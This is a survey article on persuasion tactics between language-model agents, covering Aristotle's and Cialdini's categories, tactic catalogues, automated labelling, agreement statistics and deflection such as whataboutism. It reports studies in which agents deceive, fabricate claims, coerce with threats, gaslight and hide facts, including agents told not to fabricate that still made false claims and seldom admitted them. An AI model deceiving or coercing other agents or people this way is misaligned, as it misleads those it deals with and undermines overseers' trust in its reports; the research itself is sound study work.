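# Persuasion Tactics in Discussions Between Language-Model Agents

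## What counts as a persuasion tactic between agents

In research on this subject, an agent is a large language model with a role, a goal and the ability to exchange messages or take actions over several turns. Agents increasingly work together. For example, one writes code and another reviews it, or two assistants look for a meeting time that suits both of their users. Whenever an agent acts on what another has written, the writer has a chance to steer it. A persuasion tactic is a recognisable way of trying to do so, such as citing evidence, claiming expertise or changing the subject. The agent that tries to change another's view or action is the persuader, and the agent it addresses is the listener.

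*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) defines persuasion formally. It treats an agent as a randomised function, so the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. The listener B starts with a label $y_B$, its answer to some question, and ends the exchange with a label $\hat{y}$. Persuasion succeeds when $\hat{y} = y_A$, the answer that the persuader A wanted. The definition leaves out how A changed B's answer and whether $y_A$ was right, which are the most interesting parts of the subject.

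### Debate, negotiation and hidden roles

In the simplest debate, two agents discuss a question and one tries to change the other's answer. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, built a larger version, in which one representative agent reads answers and rationales from five peers and then gives its own final answer. The experimenters told some of the peers, called adversarial agents, to argue for a wrong answer. The models were mostly of the GPT-4o generation: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma3 12B and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

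In a negotiation, the agents want different things, and something of value is at stake. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), a requester asks a holder for money, and all fifteen holders have the same instruction to prioritise keeping it. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), two agents bargain over a meeting slot for their users. The agent under study scores 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly slot or no meeting. The same team also built review tasks, in which one agent seeks approval for a flawed proposal from a second agent that holds a written policy. These tasks fall between debate and negotiation because the policy determines the right decision, but the agent seeking approval wants a different one.

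In hidden-role games, some players have to mislead the others. *Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) adapts the video game *Among Us* for Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models. Four crewmates try to finish tasks while one impostor tries to eliminate them. Players move between 14 locations and see only what happens where they are. When somebody reports a body, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to throw out. If the vote is tied, nobody is thrown out. The impostor therefore has to convince players who may have seen it not to vote it out. The agents know the rules but get no list of tactics, so they choose their own.

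### Appeals to reason, feeling and credibility

The oldest classification still in use comes from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which holds that a speech can persuade through the character of the speaker (*ethos*), the audience's frame of mind (*pathos*), or "the proof, or apparent proof" in its words (*logos*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Aristotle's Rhetoric* suggests that these three match the parts of any speech, which has a speaker, a listener and a subject. Studies of agents use a modified version of this scheme. To see how it applies, suppose two agents must decide whether a hospital should install an update to its patient-record software today.

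A logical appeal tries to persuade by reasons, evidence or inference. The persuader might write, "Both of last month's crashes came from the bug this update removes, so installing it today should stop them." The appeal counts as logical whether or not the reasoning is sound, so a "logos" label describes a message's form. The phrase "apparent proof" allows for unsound reasoning, and Aristotle's account of signs shows how similar good and bad inferences can look. He treats a woman's giving milk as conclusive evidence that she has recently had a child, but a man's fast breathing as only weak evidence of fever, since he may breathe hard without one. Both arguments have the same form. Ko and colleagues rely on this similarity when they tell adversarial agents to defend wrong answers with structured rationales, formal logic and evidence.

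An emotional appeal tries to persuade by evoking a response such as fear, sympathy, guilt or hope. For example, an agent might say, "If we wait until Monday, the night nurses will again be treating patients whose charts they cannot open." This appeals to sympathy, and it is also a good consideration, because harm to patients bears on the decision. "I would be heartbroken if you refused" also appeals to emotion, but it gives no relevant consideration. Aristotle's method for arousing emotion stays on the subject, as the first example does. He defines anger, roughly, as a painful desire for revenge for an undeserved slight, so a speaker who wants an angry jury only has to point out the features of the case that fit the definition.

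Scholars have argued over whether Aristotle was consistent about emotional appeals. He opens the *Rhetoric* by attacking earlier writers for stirring up pity and anger in jurors, which he compares to bending a measuring stick before using it. The Stanford entry reports one reading that reconciles his views, in which he objected to stock emotional set pieces but accepted emotion that arises from the case itself. That distinction is probably the one to keep for agents too. Applying it doesn't require the listening model to feel anything, since a reader can identify an emotional appeal from what the words are written to evoke.

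A credibility appeal cites the expertise, authority or trustworthiness of the speaker or of a source, as in "I have managed releases of this system for six years, and I would install this one." Aristotle held that trust had to come from the speech itself, not from prior reputation, and that a speaker earned it by showing competence, good character and good will. Agents that meet for the first time in an experiment are in much the same position, since they have no prior reputation with each other. Modern labels are broader than Aristotle's. *ToMAP* (2025), a project that trains persuader models, counts invoking an outside expert or a rule as an authority appeal, whereas Aristotle put witnesses and contracts outside the art of rhetoric. A language model that claims six years on the job is normally saying something false, so credibility appeals by these agents can easily become deceptive.

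### Deflection and information overload

A persuader can also use deflection, which moves attention away from the point at issue instead of answering it. For example, the listener might ask why the hospital's update skipped its security test, and the persuader might reply, "What should worry us is how slowly this hospital approves anything." Athenian law called this "speaking outside the subject", and Aristotle thought that well-governed states should forbid it. Idziejczak and colleagues label such moves "distraction" and add a motive, the wish to avoid suspicion. That motive is much harder to attribute in an ordinary discussion than when the speaker is known to be the impostor.

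Whataboutism is deflection that answers a criticism by accusing the critic, or someone else, of a similar fault, as in "You skipped the same test in March." The accusation may well be true, but it isn't evidence about whether the update is secure. It is relevant only if the issue is whether the critic applies the same standard to everyone. *When Agents Persuade* (2026), a study of propaganda written by language models, describes whataboutism as a charge of hypocrisy that does not disprove the opponent's argument, and leaves it for future work. The game study includes a related tactic, projection, in which a player accuses others of what it has done itself. An impostor can do this without having been criticised first.

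Information overload means giving so much detail that the listener cannot easily check it or find what matters. For example, an agent might reply, "Your security question is answered in the attached 140 configuration changes, eleven test logs and full dependency list." Overload depends on more than length. A short paragraph with six unexplained statistics can be harder to check than a long derivation that can be followed line by line. Ko and colleagues test length, a related but simpler property, when they stretch one adversary's argument from a single sentence to three paragraphs. It is also unclear how far the human idea of overload applies to models, since a model can read 140 configuration changes in seconds but may still not pick out the one that matters.

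### Cialdini's six principles

Many studies of agents use a second set of terms, from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who in the 1980s described six patterns in how people are persuaded.

- **Reciprocity.** People feel obliged to return a favour.
- **Commitment and consistency.** People who have agreed to something small are more likely to agree later to something larger along the same lines.
- **Social proof.** As *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) explains it, people comply more readily when they see that many others already have.
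- **Authority.** People tend to accept the view of an expert in place of forming their own.
- **Liking.** People prefer to say yes to those they like, including those who resemble them or pay them compliments.
- **Scarcity.** People want a thing more when it is hard to get, and *PersuasiveToM* (2025), a benchmark of persuasive dialogues, adds that urgency prompts a quick response.

The evidence behind the list is about people. Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, written in Cialdini's voice, describes a neighbourhood where residents had agreed to put a small road-safety postcard in a window. Ten days later, four times as many of them were willing to have an ugly road-safety board on their lawn as in a similar neighbourhood.

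To apply the principles to agents, researchers have to define each one by something visible in text. Smith and colleagues define commitment as getting the target to take a minor, harmless action and then likening it to the real request. They define liking as admiration placed inside the request. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses all six principles to label what agents plan and what they then post. The principles match Aristotle's appeals only loosely. Authority is close to a credibility appeal, but scarcity could be emotional pressure or a plain fact, as when the hospital's maintenance window really closes at six. Cialdini has since added a seventh principle, unity, or shared identity. Smith and colleagues have a similar but separate label for peer pressure such as "all the other language models are doing this".

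### Persuasion, deception and coercion

The word "persuasion" has a wide and a narrow use. Idziejczak and colleagues include lying among their 25 persuasion techniques. Smith and colleagues divide the field more finely, by the way in which each kind of influence works on the target's decision:

- **Persuasion** supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, so that the requested action becomes the one it prefers.
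- **Deception** plants false beliefs, and the target then reasons from wrong premises.
- **Coercion** changes the target's incentives by threatening and imposing costs, and the target complies to avoid them.

Researchers studying human targets more often ask whether the influence was hidden and how much freedom of choice it left. Smith and colleagues avoid those tests because nobody yet knows what it would mean for an AI agent to be "aware" of influence or to have its autonomy undermined. Their definition of coercion doesn't require suffering, since another agent can still damage the target's tasks, the tools it depends on and its performance records. It does require real leverage, because a threat that can't be carried out is only a claim about the future. The experimenters therefore gave the coercing agents tools that could harm their targets.

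A single message can combine persuasion, deception and coercion. Suppose a code-writing agent sends this to a reviewer: "Your policy lets you approve when the tests pass, and all twelve passed. The security team signed off this morning. If you still refuse, I will report you for missing the deadline." If the first sentence is true, it is ordinary persuasion by a logical appeal. If the security team did not sign off, the second sentence is deception, and also a credibility appeal because it relies on the team's authority. The third is coercion if the agent can file such a report. If the reviewer approves, the approval alone does not show which sentence led to it. Instructions do not reliably keep persuasion free of false claims. In the review tasks, which tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than half of the transcripts from agents told to persuade without fabricating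 contained a false claim.

Deflection and information overload fit this division badly. A persuader can hide a serious flaw among a hundred accurate details and leave the listener believing that no flaw exists, without writing a false sentence. Smith and colleagues list strategic omission as a deception technique but do not score it, because their scorer counts only statements that it can show to be false. Under that rule, much misleading behaviour would be counted as persuasion or not counted at all.

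### When a tactic helps or harms a group

A tactic that works for the persuader may leave the group better or worse off. When a question has a known answer, this effect is measured by accuracy. Ko and colleagues compare the representative agent's final choice with the correct one, with and without adversaries among its peers. The flip rate, the share of cases in which a listener abandons its first answer after persuasion, is not enough because it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If a listener gets 60 of 100 questions right and then changes 15 answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, its accuracy rises to 70 per cent. If those numbers are reversed, its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, but the flip rate is 20 per cent in both cases. Accuracy also suits hidden-role games, where the impostor's identity is a fact, and reviews in which the written policy gives clear grounds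 for rejection.

Where interests differ, the measure is joint gain, the total that the parties get between them. Suppose the meeting-slot scores apply to both users. A compromise acceptable to each gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If one agent wins its favourite slot and that slot is bad for the other, the total is still 1, but divided unequally. If both hold out and don't meet, the total is 0. Smith and colleagues often saw this when agents argued or threatened hard and then turned down a compromise. A tactic can also raise the total, at least among people. Influence at Work describes negotiation studies with business students in which about 55 per cent of groups told to get straight down to business reached agreement. Among groups told to swap personal details and find something in common first, 90 per cent did, and their deals were typically worth 18 per cent more to both sides.

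Joint gain doesn't capture every effect of persuasion. When one agent simply asks another for money, one gains exactly what the other loses, so no tactic changes the total. Joint gain also leaves out anyone who isn't part of the discussion. For example, one proposal in the review tasks would score employees on their workplace chat activity and use the scores in performance reviews, without the required privacy assessment. Two agents that quickly agreed to it might both count as successful while leaving the employees worse off.

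Some questions have no correct answer, such as whether a town should spend its money on a library or a park. For these, researchers can examine how far opinions move, how quickly and toward whom, and whether the group ends up agreeing or split into camps. *Belief Cascades* has agents read a feed and write posts and comments, and checks the targets' language for hedging, echoes of the persuader's principle and open changes of stance. This measure is the hardest to apply, because a change of opinion is neither good nor bad in itself. Aristotle offers a modest standard. He complained of jurors who "surrender to one of the litigants without really judging", meaning that they based their votes on something other than the case before them. Two groups of agents might both choose the library, one after weighing the costs and the other after reading a run of flattering posts. By Aristotle's standard,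 only the first group judged the question.

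## How tactics and their effects are catalogued and measured

To find out whether flattery swayed a group of agents, a researcher has to identify the flattering messages and then measure how much the group's position changed. Identifying the messages requires a catalogue of tactics, which another language model now usually applies.

### The catalogues in use

*Among Them* has one of the longest catalogues, with 25 techniques drawn from psychology and rhetoric and chosen to suit a hidden-role game. The techniques fall roughly into five groups.

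| What the technique does | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Gives grounds for believing or acting | appeals to logic, to emotion, to credibility and to the rules |
| Draws on the group or hurries it | bandwagon effect, appeal to urgency, appeal to relationship, exploiting confirmation bias, strategic voting suggestion |
| Distorts the facts | deception, lying, exaggeration, minimisation, gaslighting |
| Hides facts or makes them hard to check | withholding information, vagueness, feigned ignorance, information overload |
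| Turns suspicion away | distraction, projection, shifting the burden of proof, denial without evidence, humour, sarcasm, self-deprecation |

Gaslighting here means making others doubt what they saw. Shifting the burden of proof means demanding that a suspect prove its innocence instead of offering evidence of guilt. Some labels overlap, since a lie told to mislead is both lying and deception. The researchers do not regard the list as complete, and mention bribery as a possible addition for other settings. Whataboutism has no label of its own, so a tagger has to label it as projection or distraction.

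Classifying tactics as logical, emotional or credibility appeals merges most of the categories in this table. Vagueness and changing the subject don't fit any of the three, unless a labeller files them under whichever appeal they imitate. Ko and colleagues avoid having to label messages by assigning the appeals in advance. In separate conditions, they tell adversarial agents to stress their experience, to argue from formal logic and evidence, or to use vivid language that stirs emotion. An agent told to be emotional may still include some evidence, however.

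Researchers disagree about what each of the three labels covers. Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling* that earlier studies used "logos" sometimes for evidence and sometimes for reasoning. They split it into causal arguments, which reason about the observable consequences of an action, and empirical arguments, which rely on statistics, examples, anecdotes or citations. They also separate moral arguments, about duty or right and wrong, from emotional ones. Their scheme has no credibility label, so citing an expert counts as empirical.

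None of Cialdini's six principles covers the more basic tactic of giving a reason. Smith and colleagues also label peer pressure, which they call social engineering, and manipulation, which means exploiting biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. But they have no label for ordinary evidence, so an agent that won approval by reporting its test results accurately might get no labels.

*ToMAP* lists nine strategies. One combines logic and evidence, another covers emotional appeals (fear, humour, pride and guilt), and a third covers social appeals (consensus, group norms and the threat of ostracism). Authority, framing and figures of speech each have their own label. The remaining three depend on the opponent's views: stressing common ground, answering an objection before the opponent raises it, and gradual concession, which means winning agreement to a mild point before moving to a contested one.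 The list has no label for lying or changing the subject.

The earlier *Werewolf Among Us* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead labelled what each utterance did in the game, using videos of people playing hidden-role games, mostly One Night Ultimate Werewolf. Its six labels are identity declaration, accusation, interrogation, call for action, defence and evidence. "I was a villager" is an identity declaration whether or not it is true, so labellers don't have to detect lies. However, the scheme has no label for emotional appeals, and citing credentials to win trust is labelled only as defence. About 49 per cent of utterances in one set of videos and 38 per cent in the other got no label.

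### How a model labels messages

To label tactics automatically, researchers give a model a discussion and a prompt that defines each tactic with examples. *Among Them* used Gemini 1.5 Flash at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable. The model labelled the dialogues sentence by sentence and could give a sentence several labels. People then label a sample of the same material, and the researchers calculate how well their labels agree with the model's.

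Raw agreement is a poor score for this. If only one sentence in a hundred contains sarcasm, a tagger that never reports sarcasm agrees with a perfect human labeller 99 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for such cases:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

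Suppose a person and a model each decide whether ten sentences contain distraction. Both answer yes for two sentences and no for six, and they disagree about the other two, so $D_o$ is 2/10, or 0.2. Their 20 answers consist of 6 yeses and 14 noes. The chance that two answers drawn at random from these 20 differ is $2 \times 6 \times 14 / (20 \times 19)$, about 0.44. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.44, or about 0.55, although they agreed on 80 per cent of the sentences. If all eight agreements had been noes, raw agreement would still be 80 per cent, but alpha would be slightly below zero.

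*Among Them* reports an alpha of 0.56 for agreement between its tagger and human labels, based on 509 tags from 11 games. That is well above chance, but low enough to make fine comparisons unreliable. Suppose model A uses distraction in 80 of 2,000 sentences, and model B in 40 of 2,000. A tagger that correctly tags three quarters of the real cases, and wrongly tags 2.5 per cent of the other sentences, would have an alpha of about 0.57 on these sentences. It would tag 108 sentences for A and 79 for B. The true ratio of 2 to 1 would appear as less than 1.4 to 1, and most of B's tags would be mistakes. If the tagger also makes more errors on one model's style than on the other's, the results can show a difference where none exists.

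Large differences in frequency, such as one technique being ten times as common as another, are much more likely to persist despite tagging errors. The main concern is the rare techniques. The 509 tags average about 20 for each of the 25 labels, and a single overall alpha cannot show how well the tagger identified a particular technique, such as information overload.

### Why labellers disagree

Part of the trouble is the number of labels. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) had three models label 10,600 turns from charity donation dialogues using a catalogue of 41 strategies. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 on the individual strategies. It rose to between 0.44 and 0.62 when the researchers merged the strategies into broader categories, and to between 0.66 and 0.75 when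 they asked only whether a turn was persuasion or conversation management. An expert who reviewed 100 of the labels accepted 84, but it is easier to agree with a label already given than to choose the same one blind.

The examples in the scorer's prompt also affect its labels. Smith and colleagues had paid annotators check their scorer's findings. The annotators rejected about a third of those labelled manipulation, social engineering or commitment, and about a fifth of the rest. In a selection of the disagreements, the researchers found that the scorer had tended to follow its examples, which were broader than the definitions the annotators had followed. For example, the scorer found commitment when the persuader reminded the target how it had already classified something, but the definition requires the persuader to have first got the target to take a small, harmless action.

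Human labels are also an unreliable standard. The same annotators answered yes-or-no questions about each transcript, such as whether an agent had tried to persuade. Their kappa was 0.45 with the scorer but only 0.27 with each other when two of them read the same transcript. Ji and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.15 between people rating arguments on a five-point scale, and 0.32 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. A tagger's low score may therefore be due to a vague label rather than a poor model.

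Training helps annotators agree. Lai and colleagues had three annotators label the same dialogues, discuss their disagreements and try again until agreement on every label reached an alpha of about 0.6 or more. Final alphas ranged from 0.60 for evidence in one set of videos to 0.90 for identity declaration in the other. Agreement was high in both sets for labels that depend on a visible form, such as asking a question.

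Labellers can also agree well overall but less well on particular techniques. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), two experts labelled 53 model responses and reached a kappa of 0.85 with all their decisions pooled, but 0.60 when each technique counted equally, which suggests that they found the rarer techniques harder to label. The researchers used these labels to compare GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two prompts and three temperature settings, and chose Gemini to label 6,000 conversations.

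Another remedy is to have several models label the same text. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) kept a label only when all three of its models assigned it. This removes many false labels, but it lowers the counts most for the subjective categories, because the models disagreed most about those.

### A classifier trained on synthetic debates

Asking a large model to judge every sentence is slow, so Ji and colleagues trained a small one to do it. They began with 146 controversial topics and had GPT-4o write two opposing positions on each. Pairs of language-model agents then debated, with instructions to use or avoid one of four strategies (causal, empirical, emotional or moral). A checking agent could send back an argument that didn't follow the instruction, up to twice. This produced 11,420 arguments averaging 63 words.

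Five copies of GPT-4o, each playing an American with a different age, education and party, rated every argument from 1 to 5 on each strategy. The researchers averaged the ratings, rescaled them from 0 to 1, and trained RoBERTa-base, a much smaller language model, to predict them.

The classifier was trained on 101 political topics and tested on others to see how well it transferred. Its ratings were compared with GPT-4o's using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the arguments in the same order. On new arguments about the training topics, the correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.94, depending on the strategy. They barely changed on new political topics, and were still 0.85 to 0.92 on topics outside politics.

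Those figures mostly show that the small model learned to imitate GPT-4o, since GPT models also wrote the debates. Against human ratings, the final classifier scored 0.61 to 0.73, about as well as GPT-4o, and on real US presidential debates it scored 0.57 to 0.62. It did worst on less formal material, where charity appeals that people had labelled as logical scored only 0.05 higher for causal argument than other appeals, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier looks usable for formal debates between agents, but much less so for negotiation or casual talk.

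### One message under three catalogues

The number of tactics counted can depend as much on the choice of catalogue as on the quality of the tagger. In the earlier example of a hospital deciding whether to update its patient-record software, suppose the agent in favour sends this message: "All twelve tests passed. Every other hospital in the region has already installed this update. If we miss tonight's window, the night nurses will lose their charts again. And you still haven't given me one reason to wait."

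| Sentence | 25 techniques | Three appeals | Cialdini's six |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve tests passed | appeal to logic | logical | none |
| Every other hospital has installed it | bandwagon effect | none | social proof |
| The nurses will lose their charts | appeal to urgency, appeal to emotion | emotional | scarcity |
| You haven't given me a reason | shifting the burden of proof | none | none |
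| **Total** | **5** | **2** | **2** |

The three appeals and Cialdini's principles give the same total, but only one sentence counts under both. Several labels are debatable. The other hospitals' actions are some evidence that the update works, and the lost charts are a consequence as well as a sad picture, so a generous labeller could count four appeals instead of two. The burden-of-proof label fits only loosely, because the game's definition is about proving innocence.

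Studies also count tactics over different units of text, so a tactic that seems common in one study and rare in another may be equally common in both. A tagger that works sentence by sentence will find more tactics in a longer message. *ToMAP* uses GPT-4o to identify which strategies a speech contains, so three appeals to evidence in one speech count once. Smith and colleagues report the share of whole transcripts that contain a technique.

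### Tactics that depend on intent

Some labels depend on information that isn't in the text, such as the agent's intent. The 25-technique catalogue defines deception as deliberately giving misleading information, withholding as deliberately not sharing something relevant, and information overload as giving excessive detail in order to confuse. If an agent lists 140 configuration changes, a reader can't tell from the list alone whether the agent is being thorough or trying to hide a flaw.

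The same sentence can also be honest from one speaker and a lie from another. "I saw nobody in the storage room" is true from a crewmate that found the room empty, but a lie from the impostor that has just killed someone there. A labeller could use a log of the game to check whether the statement was true, but not whether a false one was meant to mislead, since a crewmate that had lost track of its own movements could make the same mistake. Withholding is even harder to label, because the labeller needs to know what the speaker knew and left out.

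Smith and colleagues use a scorer that counts only provably false statements. To look for intent, they ask the agent after each run whether it said anything it believed to be false. They treat admitted false claims as a lower bound on deliberate deception. For agents told to persuade without fabricating, only about a third of the transcripts containing a false claim were followed by an admission.

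Whether an agent admits to a false claim depends on its candour as well as its intent. Among agents told to deceive, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged its false claims in 18 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all of them. Claude's lower rate does not show that its false claims were mostly accidents.

An agent's private reasoning can also help identify its tactics. The labelling prompt in *ToMAP* gives GPT-4o the persuader's thoughts along with its speech. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* labels an agent's plan separately from the post it then writes, and the post often leaves out part of the plan. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, each requester names its chosen action before writing, though 29 per cent of these declarations fitted none of the researchers' categories. A declared plan is better evidence of intent than the message alone, but the model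 also wrote the plan, which may not describe what actually produced the message.

### Measures of effect

A **flip rate** needs a control because models sometimes change an answer simply because they are asked again. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of agents making audit judgments, includes a neutral follow-up that thanks the agent and asks it to confirm or revise its estimate. If 30 of 100 listeners flip after an argument and 12 of 100 flip after a neutral request, the argument accounts for about 18 percentage points. The study also controls for length by comparing each message containing an inducement with one padded by an irrelevant sentence, such as a note that the team meeting has moved to Thursday.

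**Shift on a belief scale.** A listener can become less sure without changing its answer. *ToMAP* asks the listener to rate its agreement with a claim $Q$, and with the opposite claim $\neg Q$, from 0 to 4. It combines the two ratings, $s(Q)$ and $s(\neg Q)$, into one score between 0 and 1:

$$S = 0.5 + \frac{s(Q) - s(\neg Q)}{8}$$

The effect is the score after the conversation minus the score before it. A listener that first rates a claim 1 and its opposite 3 has a score of 0.25. If it ends by rating both 2, its score is 0.5, a shift of 25 percentage points. Asking about both claims avoids counting general agreeableness as persuasion, because a listener that moves from 1 to 3 on both has a shift of zero. As a check, human experts read 100 conversations in which Qwen2.5-7B was the listener and guessed its final attitude from the dialogue. They matched its own rating 78 per cent of the time.

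*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* uses a finer measure. Its question has seven options, and instead of taking the listener's answer, the researchers read off the probability $p_k$ that the model gives to each option $k$ and average them:

$$b = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k \, \frac{k-1}{6}$$

A listener certain of the middle option scores 0.5. If it later assigns 60 per cent probability to that option and 40 per cent to the next one up, its score rises to about 0.57, although its most likely answer is still "neutral". Belief shifts and flip rates can easily give different results, because a listener can make a large move from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing sides, or cross the midpoint with a trivial move from 0.49 to 0.51.

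**Share of money transferred.** In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, the outcome is how much of its $100 the holder gives away. Grok 4.1 Fast reads each reply twice and records any explicit promise of a dollar amount, or zero if the reply is ambiguous. A third reading settles any difference. The two readings matched on 98.4 per cent of 8,882 turns. On 60 turns picked at random, the recorded amount differed from human annotations by an average of 22 cents, while two annotators differed from each other by 10 cents. On a larger sample weighted towards difficult replies, the average error rose to $2.41. The model was much worse at categorising transactions, with a kappa of about 0.25 against a human on that larger sample. It often called a reply a donation when the holder had only expressed an intention.

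The measured **change in group accuracy** depends on the baseline. Suppose a deciding agent gets 85 per cent right with honest peers, 78 per cent when one peer argues for a wrong answer in a neutral style, and 74 per cent when that peer uses a logical style. Accuracy with the logical style is 11 points lower than with honest peers, but only 4 points lower than with the neutral style. A study of rhetoric needs the second comparison.

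### Why a count is not an effect

Counting how often winners use a tactic doesn't show whether it works, partly because agents choose tactics to suit their situation. An impostor changes the subject when others already suspect it, so distraction could be associated with being voted out even if it improved the impostor's chances every time. In *Among Them*, players who used more persuasive phrases won less often, which may only mean that players in trouble had to explain themselves more.

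Success can also increase how often a tactic is used. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* found that games in which the holder gave something away lasted longer, and so contained more requests for money. Requests therefore look more effective than they are, because some of them came after the holder had started to give. Comparing agents doesn't isolate a tactic's effect either, since a more capable persuader may use more evidence and also do other things better.

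Researchers can isolate a tactic's effect by assigning the tactic in an experiment and keeping the rest of the situation the same. Labels are still useful for checking that the persuader followed its instructions. Ji and colleagues made this check for their synthetic debates. GPT-4o's ratings correlated strongly (0.79 to 0.86) with the instruction to use or avoid a strategy, and human raters also gave clearly higher scores to the arguments written to use it.

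## Whataboutism and other forms of deflection

A deflecting reply can be true, polite and close to the subject, so a reader often can't recognise it without knowing what came before. Linguists call the question that speakers are trying to settle at a given moment the "question under discussion". A reply deflects when it replaces that question with another without answering the original or giving a good reason to set it aside.

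Suppose two agents are planning a company's move to a new database. The planner estimates the cost at $40,000, and the reviewer objects that this leaves out data-transfer fees. The planner could address the objection by replying "It does, so add $6,000" or "No, the supplier waives them." Replying "The new database is much faster" would not address it, although that would have been a good point earlier, when the agents were discussing whether to move at all.

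### How the forms differ

The planner could avoid the reviewer's objection in several ways, each of which puts a different question in its place.

| Form | The planner's reply | The new question |
|---|---|---|
| Whataboutism | "Your March estimate left out the licence fees." | Has the reviewer made a similar mistake? |
| Distraction, or red herring | "The new database is much faster." | Is the database any good? |
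| Straw man | "So you think we should never change supplier." | Should the company ever change supplier? |
| Shifting the burden of proof | "Prove that there will be any fees." | Can the reviewer prove it? |
| Projection | "You are the one hiding costs", from a planner that is hiding some | Is the reviewer hiding costs? |

A straw man looks like an answer because it refutes something that resembles the objection. Shifting the burden of proof keeps the same subject and changes only who has to settle it. This is unfair here because the planner made the estimate and should be able to support it. Projection overlaps with whataboutism when it replies to a criticism, as it does here. Distraction is the broadest form. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a benchmark of how well models resist fallacies, defines a red herring as an argument that seems relevant but isn't.

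Labelled datasets classify these tactics differently. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026), which covers Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram posts, puts whataboutism under distraction, along with straw man, red herring and appeal to pity. It puts "appeal to hypocrisy" under attacks on reputation. It defines whataboutism as bringing in something irrelevant to switch the topic, and appeal to hypocrisy as pointing out a double standard on the same or a closely related topic. The planner's remark about the March estimate could be given either label.

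Merging the whataboutism and hypocrisy labels has a large effect on the count. Among the roughly 7,100 passages that researchers used to test one classifier, 92 had the whataboutism label and 268 had the hypocrisy label, so merging them would make the whataboutism count almost four times as large.

### Detecting whataboutism

The phrase "what about" does not reliably indicate whataboutism. "What about caching the results?" is a suggestion, and "What about the transfer fees?" is a fair objection to an estimate that omits them. Phi, Salek Faramarzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Paying Attention to Deflections* that the phrase can also challenge a statement or ask for more detail. Whataboutism can also occur without the phrase. One commenter on a news video about a death at a far-right rally in Virginia invited readers to imagine how the left would have excused an Islamist attacker, and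 the study's annotators labelled the comment as whataboutism.

The researchers collected 1,642 YouTube comments and 1,202 Twitter replies, all on divisive topics. Three annotators watched the whole video or read the whole conversation before labelling. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.65 for YouTube and 0.75 for Twitter. People seldom used whataboutism to defend themselves. More often they accused someone outside the conversation to head off an issue. A few comments labelled as whataboutism didn't clearly change the subject. One commenter replied to a report that Russia was not winning in Ukraine by asking how close the Ukrainians had got to Moscow, which the researchers read as reframing the same topic. Whether a comment changes the question under discussion is therefore a good but inexact guide to what annotators call whataboutism.

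For each comment, their detector picks the most contrasting comment from the same video or thread, then classifies the two together. It makes this choice using attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly one piece of text affects a network's processing of another. The researchers scored the detector by F1, which combines the share of flagged comments that are whataboutism with the share of whataboutism cases that the detector flags. A perfect score is 1.

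The best run scored 0.58 on YouTube and 0.75 on Twitter, compared with 0.48 and 0.71 for the best earlier methods. The averages over 50 runs were 0.52 and 0.71. Picking the comparison comment at random gave 0.50 and 0.67, so the attention weights added only two to four points. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored at most 0.65 on Twitter, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on stock phrasings than on reworded ones.

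Those models are very old, but the newer scores from the Slavic corpus are no better. Piskorski and colleagues trained a classifier for each language, which scored 0.17 on whataboutism in Bulgarian and zero in Polish and Russian. The test sets contained only 16 cases in total, so the exact scores are unreliable. Five general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored between 0.08 and 0.28 on the wider distraction category. In these tests, the models classified one sentence at a time, and a single sentence often doesn't show which question came before it. A stronger model given the whole exchange might do much better.

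Research on political even-handedness instead compares how a model treats two sides. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, list whataboutism among 38 techniques and define it much as usual, except that the criticism must be valid. They gave models 1,000 pairs of matched requests, such as one to argue that socialism is bad and another to argue that capitalism is bad. GPT-5.5 scored how differently each model treated the two subjects. On a scale where 100 per cent means no detected difference in rhetoric, GPT-5.5 itself scored 38 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 39 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41 per cent.

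That score covers all 38 techniques together, so it doesn't show how often the models used whataboutism. It also measures asymmetry, so a model that deflected criticism of socialism and of capitalism in the same way could get full marks.

### When the reply is a fault

Philosophers have long discussed a close relative of whataboutism called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, describes it as rejecting advice because the adviser doesn't follow it. The usual mistake is to treat the adviser's inconsistency as enough reason to reject the advice. For example, a doctor who smokes can still be right that smoking is harmful.

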